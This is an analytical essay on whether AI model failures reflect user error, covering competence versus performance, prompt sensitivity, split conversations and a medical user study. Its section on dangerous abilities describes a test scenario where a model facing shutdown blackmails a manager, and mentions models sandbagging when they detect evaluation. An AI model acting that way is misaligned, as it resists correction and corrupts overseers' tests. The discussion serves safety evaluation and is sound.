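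Sometimes the subject still fails after researchers remove an obstacle. Chimpanzees raised among people don't learn to speak, perhaps only because their throats can't form the sounds. So researchers raised a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky in a human family and taught him American Sign Language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar that lets signers build new sentences. Since signing removed the most obvious excuse, Firestone thinks it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

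Firestone's corresponding example for machines comes from image recognition. Researchers trained nine neural networks to judge whether two shapes were the same or different, and all nine stayed at or near chance. Firestone considered possible excuses for the failure, but the networks had the same two answers to choose from as people did, the pictures were simple and not obviously tailored to human eyes, and even ducklings can manage tasks of this kind. On one problem that people learned from six examples, the best network was still not clearly above chance after a million examples. He concluded that the difference between the networks and people was probably deep, but allowed that some other test might show otherwise.

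The researchers who trained the networks had gone further and described a "fundamental inability" in feedforward networks, where signals travel in only one direction. Firestone noted that Christina Funke and others had already found an inefficient brute-force solution. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, then argued that, contrary to earlier suggestions, visual reasoning tasks might not require feedback. The nine failures are good evidence about those nine networks and how they were trained, but much weaker evidence about every network of that type. A critic who goes from "this chatbot failed" to "language models can't" makes the same leap.

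### What can hide an ability

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, apply the distinction between competence and performance to language models. They define competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions, which avoids the question of whether a model "knows" anything in the human sense. A student can perform well without competence by cheating, or perform badly despite being competent because of panic. Millière and Rathkopf complain that people who study language models look for the equivalent of cheating but rarely for the equivalent of panic. They use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the mistake of assuming that a failure always means the ability is missing, when something else may have caused it.

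One such cause is too little computation. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can repeat its internal processing a variable number of times before it answers. It had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in mason jars and "had to get larger jars because the ___ were too big". It favoured "jars" after a few rounds, but with more rounds on the same prompt it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks". Someone who uses a product on a low reasoning setting may get the equivalent of the early answer.

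A model can also fail because of something inside the network. Small networks trained on clock arithmetic, in which 9 plus 5 makes 2, can develop a general method and still get new sums wrong because answers they memorised earlier interfere with it. In one sense, these networks already have the ability. But their errors don't support the user-error reply, because the user didn't cause the interference and more training removed it.

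The remaining cause, which matters most for prompting, is that a test may require something besides the ability it is meant to measure. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, tested this on 13 openly available models from five families, with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They measured each ability with a more demanding method and a less demanding one. To test grammar, for instance, the more demanding method showed a model "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs" and asked which was more correct, 1 or 2. The less demanding method compared the probabilities the model gave the two sentences. For reasoning puzzles, they compared letting the model write its own answer with checking which of several given answers it gave the highest probability. One puzzle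 said that a chair and a coat together cost $13 and that the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but $3 is a tempting wrong answer.

The less demanding methods generally gave better results, and the gap was mostly larger for smaller models. It also shrank during one model's training. But in the Pythia family, the gap barely changed with size on several of the tasks, and on the puzzles like the one about the coat, the relation between size and gap wasn't statistically significant. Hu and Frank also used only one wording for each question about grammar or word prediction.

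These results show that a wrong answer can coexist with relevant knowledge, but they support defenders less than they might seem to. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a model that can't answer a test about other people's false beliefs in the required format may still assign higher probability to the right completion. But chatbot users get the written answer, so knowledge that shows up only in the probabilities doesn't help them. The shrinking gap also suggests that the excuse should become weaker as models grow. The models in the experiment were small by current standards and weren't trained to follow instructions, so how far this holds for today's chatbots is a guess.

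Comparisons with people can also be unfair when the people get more preparation than the models. Millière and Rathkopf describe a study in which Lakretz and colleagues found that people did better than language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in sentences with nested clauses. Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received none. When he added a few worked examples to the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences more deeply nested than any the people had seen. The gap in the earlier study was therefore partly due to the difference in preparation.

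Lampinen's result is a good answer to the claim that people can handle these sentences and language models can't. It is a weaker answer to someone who typed a question into a chatbot and got nonsense, because that person had no training session to pass on to the model. Whether they should have provided one depends on what the task and the product led them to expect.

It is also hard to tell which of a task's demands are separate from the ability being tested. Webb and colleagues had reported that language models do as well as people on letter puzzles such as "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" Lewis and Mitchell found that models did worse when the alphabet was shuffled, and concluded that they lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the new alphabet, which models do badly unless they can run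 code. Millière and Rathkopf agree, and they may well be right about analogy. But if defenders may count any step a model does badly as a separate demand, they can defend the claim that it has any ability. The distinction also helps little when someone needs the whole task done, because a model that reasons well but miscounts still gets the answer wrong.

### When the prompt contains most of the answer

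Branwen asks whether any prompt works, but if the prompt may contain anything, it may contain the answer. Harding and Sharadin's account of capability addresses this problem. They start from what they take to be AI researchers' working definition, that a model can do a task if it does the task reliably under some conditions. The conditions include the prompt, the settings and the rest of the harness. They object that a model can produce right answers while doing something other than the task. If a user types "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" and the model answers 57, the answer is correct, but the model hasn't added the numbers.

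So they consider only the cases where the model is "trying", meaning that the best explanation of its output is that it was aimed at the task. They don't mean that the model has intentions. On their account, a model can do a task if there are some conditions in which it reliably succeeds, across many examples, when it tries. If a model is trying, its output should change when someone changes the relevant facts and stay the same when someone changes only the wording. If you replace 23 with 24 in the prompt above, the model will presumably still answer 57, so it wasn't trying to add.

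Suppose someone attaches a lease and asks when the tenant may leave, and the model gives the wrong date. A defender of the model gets the right date by writing, "Clause 14 lets the tenant leave on 1 March 2028. When may the tenant leave?" That prompt may work every time, so the model passes on the simpler definition. To apply Harding and Sharadin's test, we would change the date in the lease to 2029 and keep the prompt the same. If the model still answers 2028, it was copying the date from the prompt, and its earlier success is no evidence that it can read leases.

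A different defender writes, "Look for a break clause and check its notice period." If the model's answer now changes to match changes in the lease, the model is reading the lease, and the success counts as evidence of its ability. The hint also works for other leases, and someone can write it without knowing the answer.

In a prompt between these two, the user identifies clause 14 as the break clause and leaves the model to work out the date. If the model succeeds, that is evidence that it can interpret a break clause, but not that it can find one in forty pages. A success shows less about the model's abilities when the user has done more of the task in the prompt.

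The prompt that revealed the date order in Dana's file fails the same test. If the model gets an American file with the same prompt, a program that follows the prompt will misread the dates.

The test has weaknesses, some of which Harding and Sharadin point out. It can't distinguish two abilities that always lead to the same behaviour. For some tasks, such as translation, nearly any change to the wording changes the task. A model that "tries" on only a few examples could pass by succeeding on those, so they advise caution when the model doesn't count as trying on most examples. They also say that a model lacks an ability if no conditions bring it out, but nobody can check every possible prompt. Their account therefore keeps Branwen's asymmetry, though it closes the loophole in his question.

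Harding and Sharadin also distinguish what a model can do in general from what it can do in a particular product. If Dana's harness passes on only ten rows of her file, the model may be able to infer date order even though the product she uses can't infer it from that file. A defender who responds by testing the model directly on the whole file has tested a different system from the one she used.

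### The best prompt and the usual ones

Much of the quarrel comes from two different ways of turning success rates into a verdict. Let $S(p)$ be the share of attempts that succeed with prompt $p$, and let $w(p)$ be the share of users who write that prompt. The best-case success rate is the highest that any allowed prompt achieves:

$$S_{\text{best}} = \max_p S(p)$$

The expected success rate is the average over the prompts that people actually write:

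$$S_{\text{expected}} = \sum_p w(p)\,S(p)$$

A model's best-case performance measures its capability, or what it can do under some suitable conditions. Its expected success rate measures its reliability, or how often it succeeds under the conditions in which people actually use it.

| Prompt | Share of users | Success rate | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short request | 70% | 10% | 7 points |
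| Request with some background | 25% | 40% | 10 points |
| Detailed request with an example | 5% | 95% | 4.75 points |

The model succeeds 95% of the time in the best case, when the request is detailed, and its expected success rate across ordinary users is 21.75%. A defender who cites the first rate and a critic who cites the second are both right about the model, but they can keep contradicting each other as long as neither says which rate they mean.

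The reply can therefore refute the claim that a model cannot do a task, since one prompt that succeeds repeatedly without giving away the answer is enough to show that it can. It does not refute the claim that the model is unreliable at the task, because the 22% already included the 95%. To refute that, a defender would have to show that most people write better prompts than the critic supposed, or that their prompts work better.

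Advice is still worth giving. If half the people who write short requests switched to the detailed one, the expected rate would rise from about 22% to 51.5%. That would be a large improvement with no change to the model, but the rate stays at about 22% until people take the advice.

The average success rate also depends on whether it is calculated across users or requests. If people who write detailed requests each use the model twenty times as often as other users, about 57% of requests succeed, although the average across users is still 22%. A company that counts requests and a journalist who interviews customers could honestly report success rates 35 points apart.

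Someone who tries many prompts and reports the best one will tend to overstate how well it works, and people who defend a model by sharing a favourite prompt rarely mention how many they discarded. Suppose fifty prompts each succeed half the time, and a tester runs each one ten times. There is about a 94% chance that at least one will succeed eight times or more, and the tester may then report that it works 80% of the time. Testing that prompt again on fresh examples would bring its success rate back towards 50%.

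Critics overreach too, by treating an ordinary set-up as the best case. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, audited 18,574 academic papers that evaluated language models. An estimated 52.5% of the abstracts stated their conclusions about "AI" as a whole instead of the models tested. Of the full papers on models that can reason before answering, only 21.2% disclosed whether the researchers had switched reasoning on. Where the gap between the tested models and the best available at the time could be measured, the median paper's models were well behind. Gringras and Salahshoor didn't rerun any of the tests, so they can't tell which conclusions a stronger model would overturn. A reader who sees "AI fails at diagnosis" in one of these abstracts may be reading about a small, cheap model with its reasoning turned off.

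A critic can avoid the problem by making a narrower claim. "This model, with these settings, got 30 of 100 cases wrong when doctors typed their own questions" would still be true if someone found a better prompt. In everyday complaints, people often say a tool "can't" do something when they mean they can't depend on it. A defender who shows that the tool can do it may not have answered the complaint.

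### When the ability is a dangerous one

Safety testers want to know whether a model can do harmful things, such as helping someone break into a computer system. They look for prompts, tools and settings that bring out what the model can do, a process called elicitation. If they do this badly, the model can fail at tasks it is capable of, which makes the result falsely reassuring. Critics who test a model carelessly can underestimate it in the same way.

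Gringras and Salahshoor report that Apollo Research, a safety organisation, observed that models which fail without tools or other support often succeed when testers supply them. They also report that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that on some tasks for agents, the elicitation method made a much larger difference than the model version. So a developer who tests a bare model and finds no dangerous ability may have learned mostly about the test. Kaur notes that models can also underperform strategically when they detect an evaluation, a problem Dana never faced. In that case, a failure reflects something other than a lack of ability.

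Kaur calculates how much reassurance a clean test gives. Suppose a tester sends 520 harmful requests, the number in the public set AdvBench, and gets no harmful output. If the model produces harm either once in 100 requests or once in 200, this result cuts the odds of the higher rate to about a fourteenth of what they were. If the choice is between once in 1,000 and once in 2,000, the odds fall only to 77% of what they were. Skilled testing can give much stronger evidence. If a campaign would succeed 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against a safe one, a single failed campaign is as strong evidence of safety as roughly 4,400 requests without harmful output in the second comparison. Kaur works at the research lab of a security company, which has an interest in skilled testing, but the calculations are easy to check.

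Kaur points out that a single harmful output, if others can reproduce it, settles whether a model is capable of producing it at all, which no number of clean results can do. But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that proof of an ability reveals little about when a system will use it or how reliably it will succeed. Testers often have to build an unusual situation to elicit misbehaviour.

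Suppose a model in a test manages email for a made-up company, learns that the company will shut it down, and finds a message it could use to blackmail the manager responsible. It writes the blackmail email in 60 of 100 runs. The testers have shown that the model can behave this way without being told to, and a developer would be wrong to dismiss the result because the company was fictional. But the 60% rate applies only to that scenario. If something equivalent came up once in a million real conversations, the overall rate would be 0.6 per million. Behaviour that rare can still be serious, because a billion conversations would include 600 cases.

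Harding and Sharadin's test also applies here. If the testers' prompt had told the model to do whatever it took to survive, obedience might better explain the email. The testers could remove that line, or change the manager's plans so that blackmail would achieve nothing, and see whether the emails stop.

Whether the best case or the expected rate matters more depends on who is choosing the prompts. Ordinary users don't search for the prompt that makes a model misbehave, so the expected rate is the better guide to accidents. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack will keep rewording the request until something works, then share the wording with others. The best case is more relevant to that risk, even if only one user in a million would write the prompt.

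## How much wording and missing information matter

Ordinary users' success rate depends on the prompts they write, but people who blame user error rarely say what was wrong with a prompt. It may have left out information the task requires, or included everything needed and failed because of how the user happened to phrase or space it.

A prompt is underspecified when it lacks information the task requires. For example, no heating engineer could answer "What size radiator do I need for the back bedroom?" without details such as that the room is 4 metres by 3, with a 2.4-metre ceiling, double glazing and one outside wall. If a model answers anyway and recommends a radiator that turns out to be too small, a defender can fairly point to the missing measurements. But an engineer would have asked for them, so the model also did badly by guessing.

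*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of prompt sensitivity, a change in performance when someone rewords a prompt without changing its meaning. The researchers gave a model a multiple-choice question about which animal does not lay eggs, with chickens, dogs, frogs and turtles as the options. The model chose dogs when the word "Answers" stood above the options, but chickens when the researchers changed it to "ANSWERS". The capital letters don't excuse the wrong answer. A defender who posts the version that worked shows how to avoid the error, but also shows that the model has a defect.

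### How much of the variation came from the marking

In 2024, Sclar and colleagues measured how much formatting alone could affect accuracy by varying spacing, capital letters and the characters that separate the parts of a prompt. Formats with the same meaning differed by up to 76 accuracy points, according to Sadrieh (2026) in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*. That was the widest gap they found, so it is a poor guide to how much accuracy a typical user would lose. Sadrieh also cites a test of Llama-2-70B-chat, an open model from Meta, which scored only 9% with its worst prompt and 45 points more with its best.

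In *Flaw or Artifact*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) suspected that much of this variation came from the marking. Researchers often marked multiple-choice answers by comparing the probabilities a model gave to the options, and open answers with a program that searched for a fixed pattern. A model that replies "dogs, because the other three lay eggs" can lose the mark if the program is searching for a "B". Hua and colleagues put questions from six benchmarks to seven models, using 12 prompt templates that changed the instructions and layout but not the question. They marked the answers in the usual way, then had another language model judge whether each reply meant the same as the correct answer.

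On one set of science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates under the usual marking, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a language model marked the answers instead, the standard deviation fell to half a point. The ranking of the four open models also became much steadier, with the average correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means identical rankings. The two ways of marking gave similarly steady results on mathematics problems, where the usual program could already recognise equivalent expressions, so a program can mark fairly if it isn't too rigid.

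Much of the earlier alarm therefore came from how the models were evaluated, just as Apple's signal bars had exaggerated the iPhone 4's losses. But Hua and colleagues also had people mark the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark, and all 12 templates gave the same result, right or wrong, on only 73% of the questions. On the other 27%, a harmless change of template changed whether the answer was right. The researchers had turned off random sampling, so chance explains little of this variation.

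A steady average can hide such changes because gains and losses cancel out. Let $a_{it}$ be 1 if the model answers question $i$ correctly under template $t$, and 0 if it doesn't. The average score for a template with $n$ questions is

$$A_t = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_{it}$$

Suppose a model answers four questions. With one template it gets the first three right, and with another it gets the last three right. The average $A_t$ is 75% both times, even though two of the four questions switch between right and wrong. $A_t$ matters for choosing between models, but someone with a single question cares only about that question's $a_{it}$.

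Sadrieh measured the variation question by question. On average, 54% of it came from the combination of a particular phrasing with a particular question, and on some tasks more than 70% did. One template was rarely the best or the worst for every question. This makes it hard to learn the right phrasing, because a wording that helps with one question may hurt on another.

### Medical questions and lists of genes

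Some studies from 2026 sound more alarming than Hua and colleagues' results. In *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, Alkaeed (2026) tested GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and three medical models on reworded medical exam questions. Changing the sentence structure lowered the share of valid responses from 98–99% to 93–95%, in tests of 100 samples each. Alkaeed called such unpredictability "unacceptable" in high-stakes settings. Five more failures per hundred would matter in a hospital, but the drop is fairly small, and the models were old by 2026. The rewording also sometimes changed the meaning of the question. One supposed synonym replaced "auscultation" (listening to the sounds of the body) with "stethoscope".

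Riasat (2026), in *When Stability Fails*, tested the much newer GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model received a table of 127 genes with borderline evidence of a difference between two kinds of tissue, and had to pick the 20 most likely to be real findings. Riasat compared two prompts and described them as semantically equivalent. GPT-5.2's two lists had 17 genes in common, Gemini's had 3 and Claude's had all 20.

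Gemini produced very different lists from Riasat's two prompts, but the prompts contained different instructions. In one, Riasat asked the model to use both the size of the difference and the statistical evidence. In the other, Riasat asked it to go primarily by size and use the evidence only to break ties. A biologist given those two instructions would probably produce two different lists, so Claude's identical lists may be the more worrying result. Riasat acknowledges that the change of emphasis may have changed the task. The comparison therefore can't show whether a model is sensitive to wording or is following a new instruction.

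The marking had a similar problem. In another task, Riasat asked for a ranking based on both criteria but marked it against a ranking based on statistical evidence alone. GPT-5.2 matched only 5 of the 20 genes on that list, but it may have given reasonable weight to the other criterion. No such mismatch excuses a failure in a further ranking task, where Claude listed 20 gene names per run that weren't in the table. The invented names recurred across runs, so someone who checked Claude's answer by asking again might well have trusted it.

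Qin and colleagues looked inside 50 open models instead of marking their answers. They measured how much each combination of words contributes to the right answer, beyond what its parts contribute separately. For a two-word idiom such as "green hand", meaning a beginner, the contribution is

$$I = v(\text{green, hand}) - v(\text{green}) - v(\text{hand}) + v(\text{neither})$$

where $v$ measures how strongly the model favours the right answer when it can see only those words of the input. They then compared the contributions under two equivalent templates. Even when the final answer stayed the same, 60–80% of the strong contributions in their case studies either reversed direction or changed greatly in size. A user sees only the answer, so these internal changes aren't failures in themselves. But they suggest that a model can reach the same right answer by quite different routes, some of them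 presumably easier to upset than others.

Qin and colleagues found less of this instability in larger models, in models fine-tuned to follow instructions, and in dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. They also found less when the prompt contained worked examples. Of these factors, users control only the choice of model and the examples.

Why should equivalent prompts have different effects at all? Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, compared the lists of numbers with which a model represents two prompts internally. They expected a good classifier to bring equivalent inputs closer together from layer to layer, as an image-recognition network did in their tests. The language models moved them further apart. If $h$ is the internal representation and $p$ is the probability of the right next token, then approximately

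$$|\Delta \log p| \leq \lVert \nabla_h \log p \rVert \cdot \lVert \Delta h \rVert$$

The answer can change more when the two representations are far apart ($\Delta h$) or when the output responds steeply to small changes ($\nabla_h$). A high limit on that change doesn't prove that the answer does change much, so Liu and Chu also forced the two representations to match at a chosen layer, and the sensitivity fell. This is good evidence that the difference arises inside the model, although the largest model they tested had only 4 billion parameters.

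Most of the disagreement between these studies can be explained. Rigid marking accounts for much of the difference between Hua and colleagues' steady averages and the large swings reported earlier. Model age probably explains some of the rest. Sadrieh found that the larger Llama 2 model varied slightly more between prompts than the smaller one, whereas Qin and colleagues found that size helped, but they were measuring different things. The task matters too, and it changed within Riasat's comparison. In Hua and colleagues' human-marked sample, all 12 templates agreed on 88% of simple factual questions but on only 52% of graduate-level science questions, perhaps because wording more easily changes a model's answer when the question is near the limit of its ability.

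### When the facts arrive over several messages

People often spread the necessary information over several messages. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested how much this hurts model performance. One of their problems asks how long Jay will take to have 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour but loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes. (He gains 12 an hour, so it takes five hours.) In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then adds one fact per message.

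Laban and colleagues split 600 requests in this way, covering code, database queries, commands for other software, mathematics, captions for tables, and summaries. They ran each request ten times on each of 15 models, with another language model playing the user. To check that the rewording wasn't to blame, they also put all the pieces into one message as a bulleted list. These are some of the average scores out of 100:

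| Model and task | Original request | All pieces in one message | One piece per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, code | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| o3, database queries | 92.0 | 83.3 | 35.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, software commands | 97.8 | 98.1 | 36.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, mathematics | 85.4 | 87.2 | 70.0 |

Across all models and tasks, performance fell by 5% with the bulleted list and by 39% with the split conversations. The split conversations mainly made the models less reliable. A model's score in its better runs (the 90th percentile) fell by only 16%, but the gap between its better and worse runs more than doubled. In the previous section's terms, the best case fell much less than the expected rate.

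The models tended to answer too early, filling in missing details with guesses. When the real details arrived, they relied too heavily on their earlier, wrong answers. In a smaller test of two models, splitting a request across two messages was enough to cause the problem. With the temperature set to zero, good and bad runs still differed by about 30 points. Repeating every earlier fact in each new message raised GPT-4o's average on four of the tasks from 59 to 65, still far below the 93 it scored on the original requests.

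Few people reveal exactly one fact per message, and Laban and colleagues admit that their conversations don't represent real ones. They think real conversations probably go worse, because users wander off the subject and may never supply the missing fact. The scoring also favoured the split conversations. In the conference version of the study, Laban and colleagues (2026) point out that a model got credit for its best answer at any stage, so it could have several tries at a split request but only one at a complete request. *Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) reports that the program marking the software commands rejects some correct answers for small formatting errors, so those results are weaker evidence.

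Newer models do somewhat better. Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward, and The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* puts the new loss at 33%, with some models losing only 10–20% on Python tasks. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test that September in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, using five models that included GPT-5.6 Luna and the much older GPT-4o. The loss varied by model and task, and models that scored higher on complete requests didn't necessarily do better on split ones.

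Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, made the conversations harder by having the simulated user also correct earlier details and switch tasks. GPT-5.5 fell from 99% to 80.5% on school mathematics. On 50 software repair tasks it fell only from 86% to 80%, while GPT-5.1 fell from 72% to zero. GPT-5.1's zero was partly due to the test's limit of 100 tool calls per message, which it easily used up. DeepSeek V3.2, whose score did not fall, was allowed 200.

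Li and colleagues also tested how much harm a model's own earlier replies do. They took finished conversations, replaced each of the model's replies before the last with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model answer again. Scores rose by only 2.7 points on average. But in 237 conversations that had gone badly, they also replaced one reply at a time, and in 64% of them at least one replacement improved the result. Trying several replacements makes it more likely that one will help by chance, so for one model they compared the edits with simple reruns, and the edits still helped more. In such a conversation, the user may have written every message well and still got a wrong answer because the model's own earlier replies helped mislead it.

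*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) argues that the problem lies in the interaction between the user and the model, with models misreading what the user wants rather than lacking the ability. When the researchers added a component that turns the user's messages into one explicit instruction before the model answers, the losses shrank. Laban and colleagues' finding about the better runs also suggests that most of the ability is still there. But this hardly supports the user-error reply, since the improvement came from changing the harness while the users changed nothing.

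When a product searches documents before answering, the wording of a question may cause a failure before the language model reads anything. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation* (2026) reports that splitting a question into conversational pieces changed which documents the search returned, even when the meaning stayed the same. Performance dropped on average with every search method tested.

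The usual advice is to start a new conversation and put everything into one message, and the bulleted-list results suggest this should work well. The Decoder reports a convenient way to do this from the researchers, which is to have the model summarise all the requests and paste the summary into a new chat. But a defender who gives this advice can't also claim that the user left something out, because the single message contains the same facts as the original conversation.

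### Threats, tips and expert personas

Some prompting advice adds no information. Sergey Brin, a cofounder of Google, said that "models tend to do better if you threaten them", and others recommend promising the model money. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues at the Wharton School tested both ideas in *I'll pay you or I'll kill you* (2025). They compared nine variations with a plain prompt on five models, running nearly 5,000 trials per prompt on each model, according to Aktagon's *Do Threats and Tips Actually Improve AI Performance* (2026). Neither threats nor tips had a meaningful effect on overall performance. Accuracy on individual questions sometimes changed dramatically, but the researchers found no reliable way to predict which prompt would help with which question. So someone who reports getting the right answer after threatening a model may be telling the truth, but the report doesn't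 help others choose a prompt.

Knowledge at Wharton's *Why You Shouldn't Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert* describes tests of six models on graduate-level questions in science, engineering and law. Telling a model to act as an expert did not consistently improve accuracy and sometimes made the answers worse. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all encouraged users to assign such roles, so a user could follow the developers' guidance and get no improvement in accuracy. Meincke told Penn Today that people had expected personas to help when language models first appeared, but "it matters less today". The tests measured accuracy, though, and a persona may still be a useful way to tell the model what tone or level of detail the user wants.

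The evidence on politeness is thinner. Alkaeed cites earlier work by Salinas and Morstatter, who found that a polite expression or an extra space could change a model's predictions on classification tasks. The changed predictions aren't necessarily better, and the first Wharton report, *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent* (2025), gives a reason for caution about claims that they are. In it, Meincke and colleagues showed that small changes in the prompt or in how success was measured could make the same model look very different.

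The instruction to "think step by step", known as chain-of-thought prompting, also seems to be losing its value. Wharton Generative AI Labs' *Research and Insights* lists a report called "The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting". A likely reason is that many newer models reason before they answer anyway.

These results weaken the user-error reply when the user's supposed mistake was not telling the model that it was a world-class engineer, because on average that phrase didn't improve accuracy when researchers tested it. They don't weaken the reply when the user left out something any expert would need, such as a room's measurements.

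### Training the sensitivity away

If the fault lies in the model, developers should be able to reduce it without changing what users write. Sadrieh tried to do this with four models from two families. Training a model on several phrasings of each instruction is the obvious method, but the phrasings can interfere with each other. During training, each phrasing implies a small change to each of the model's parameters. For 57% of the parameters, at least two phrasings implied changes in opposite directions, and averaging the changes cancelled about a fifth of their total size.

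One of Sadrieh's methods, Prompt-TIES, discards the smallest changes, takes a majority vote on the direction for each parameter, and averages only the changes that agree with the majority. Suppose three phrasings imply changes of +3, +2 and −2. The plain average is +1, but the average of the two that agree is +2.5. A second method, Prompt-DARE, discards changes at random and scales up the rest before taking the vote. When Sadrieh trained all of a model's parameters, these methods nearly halved the variance between phrasings of the same question, with little loss of accuracy. A typical swing therefore shrank by somewhat less than 30%, because the standard deviation is the square root of the variance. Other training methods raised average accuracy but didn't reliably make individual answers steadier.

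Chen and colleagues did something similar for split conversations, using five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They first trained each model to ask for missing details, or wait for them, instead of guessing. Then they trained a copy that saw the facts spread over a conversation to give final answers closer to those of a copy that saw them all in one message. On mathematics problems, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy in split conversations rose from 44.7% to 71.7%, which matches the 71.5% it had originally scored with everything in one message. Across the five models, training closed between 75% and 100% of the gap. After training, the smallest model scored 7.6 points lower than before when it received all the facts at once.

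Chen and colleagues also tried four remedies that needed no training. One was a standing instruction to wait until all the information had arrived, which is the kind of advice a defender of the model might easily give a user. The remedies helped only slightly and sometimes made things worse.

In both experiments, training made the models less sensitive while the wording of the test prompts stayed the same. So the sensitivity was a property of the models, at least for small open ones. A defender could object that rewriting the prompt also fixes the failure without changing the model, so the prompt could equally be called the cause. The same was true of the iPhone 4, where either a case or a better antenna would have reduced the signal loss. The answer depends on whether the original prompt contained what the task required. If it did, a competent reader would have managed with it, and the rewrite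 compensated for a weakness in the model.

Training can't supply information that is missing from a request. A model can't learn the size of somebody's back bedroom in advance, though Chen and colleagues' first stage of training suggests that it can learn to ask. It would also be unwise to train a model to ignore all small differences in wording, because some of them change what the request means. A biologist who asks for genes ranked primarily by the size of the difference wants a different list from a biologist who asks for both criteria.

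## What happens when ordinary people use capable models

The experiments on wording and split conversations mostly used prompts that researchers or other models had written. They show ways a model can fail, but ordinary people may avoid those failures, cause new ones, or overlook a good answer. A better test is to give one group of people a realistic problem and a model, and a similar group the same problem without the model.

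### Ten medical scenarios and 1,298 adults

Bean, Payne and colleagues ran such a test on medical advice in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, which appeared as a preprint in April 2025 and in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios in which someone falls ill in everyday life, and agreed on the right response to each. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. Four other doctors then listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms in each scenario.

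The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to join a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home. They matched each group to the national population. Each participant took one or two scenarios and answered what kind of care the patient needed, on a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance, and which medical conditions lay behind that choice. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. Each group produced 600 answers.

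Bean and colleagues also gave the models the full text of each scenario with no participant in between. Then they searched the participants' conversations for any condition on the doctors' list.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, given the full scenario | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant | Chose the right care, given the full scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
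| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants who consulted a model named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right care about as often, but had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. If 34% of the model users named one, about 48% of the control group did.

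The marking may partly explain why the models did better than their users at naming conditions. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, so longer answers were more likely to be marked correct, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. The question about care had one right answer, and the models alone averaged 56.3% on it. A user who pasted in the whole scenario and followed the reply would therefore still have chosen the wrong care more than four times in ten.

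### Where the right answers got lost

The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when given the full scenario, but mentioned one in only about 69% of conversations with participants. The rate therefore fell by roughly 26 points in conversation, and by at least another 34 points between the conversation and the participant's final answer.

Users and models both contributed to the first loss. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's opening message gave only part of the necessary information, and the user added symptoms later in only seven of those. One person given the gallstones scenario never said where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

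In other conversations the model responded poorly to the information users gave it. Twice it started with a correct suggestion and then added wrong ones when the user gave more detail. Twice it built its reply around a single unimportant term, in one case "Saudi Arabia". In one conversation it recommended calling both an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency line.

Two conversations about bleeding around the brain are harder to classify. Both users told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It told the first to lie down in a dark room and correctly told the second to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues treat this as inconsistency because the messages were so similar. But only the second user said that the headache had come on suddenly, which is a classic sign of a bleed, so a defender of the model could say that the first user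 left out a vital fact. However, a severe headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can also mean meningitis, so the advice to rest was dangerous even without that detail, and a doctor would have asked how the pain began.

More accuracy was lost after the model had mentioned a right condition than before. Users rarely got a clear answer. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and only 34% of these were right. Of the conditions participants finally listed, 38.7% were right, which is hardly better than picking from the suggestions at random. Without medical training, participants had little basis for choosing, and two of them explained their choices partly by how human or confident the model seemed. Command R+ mentioned a relevant condition more often than the other models, yet its users named the fewest. Users were randomly assigned to models, so the way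 a model presents its suggestions may also matter, although the differences between the three groups were small.

### Whether "the users did it wrong" explains the result

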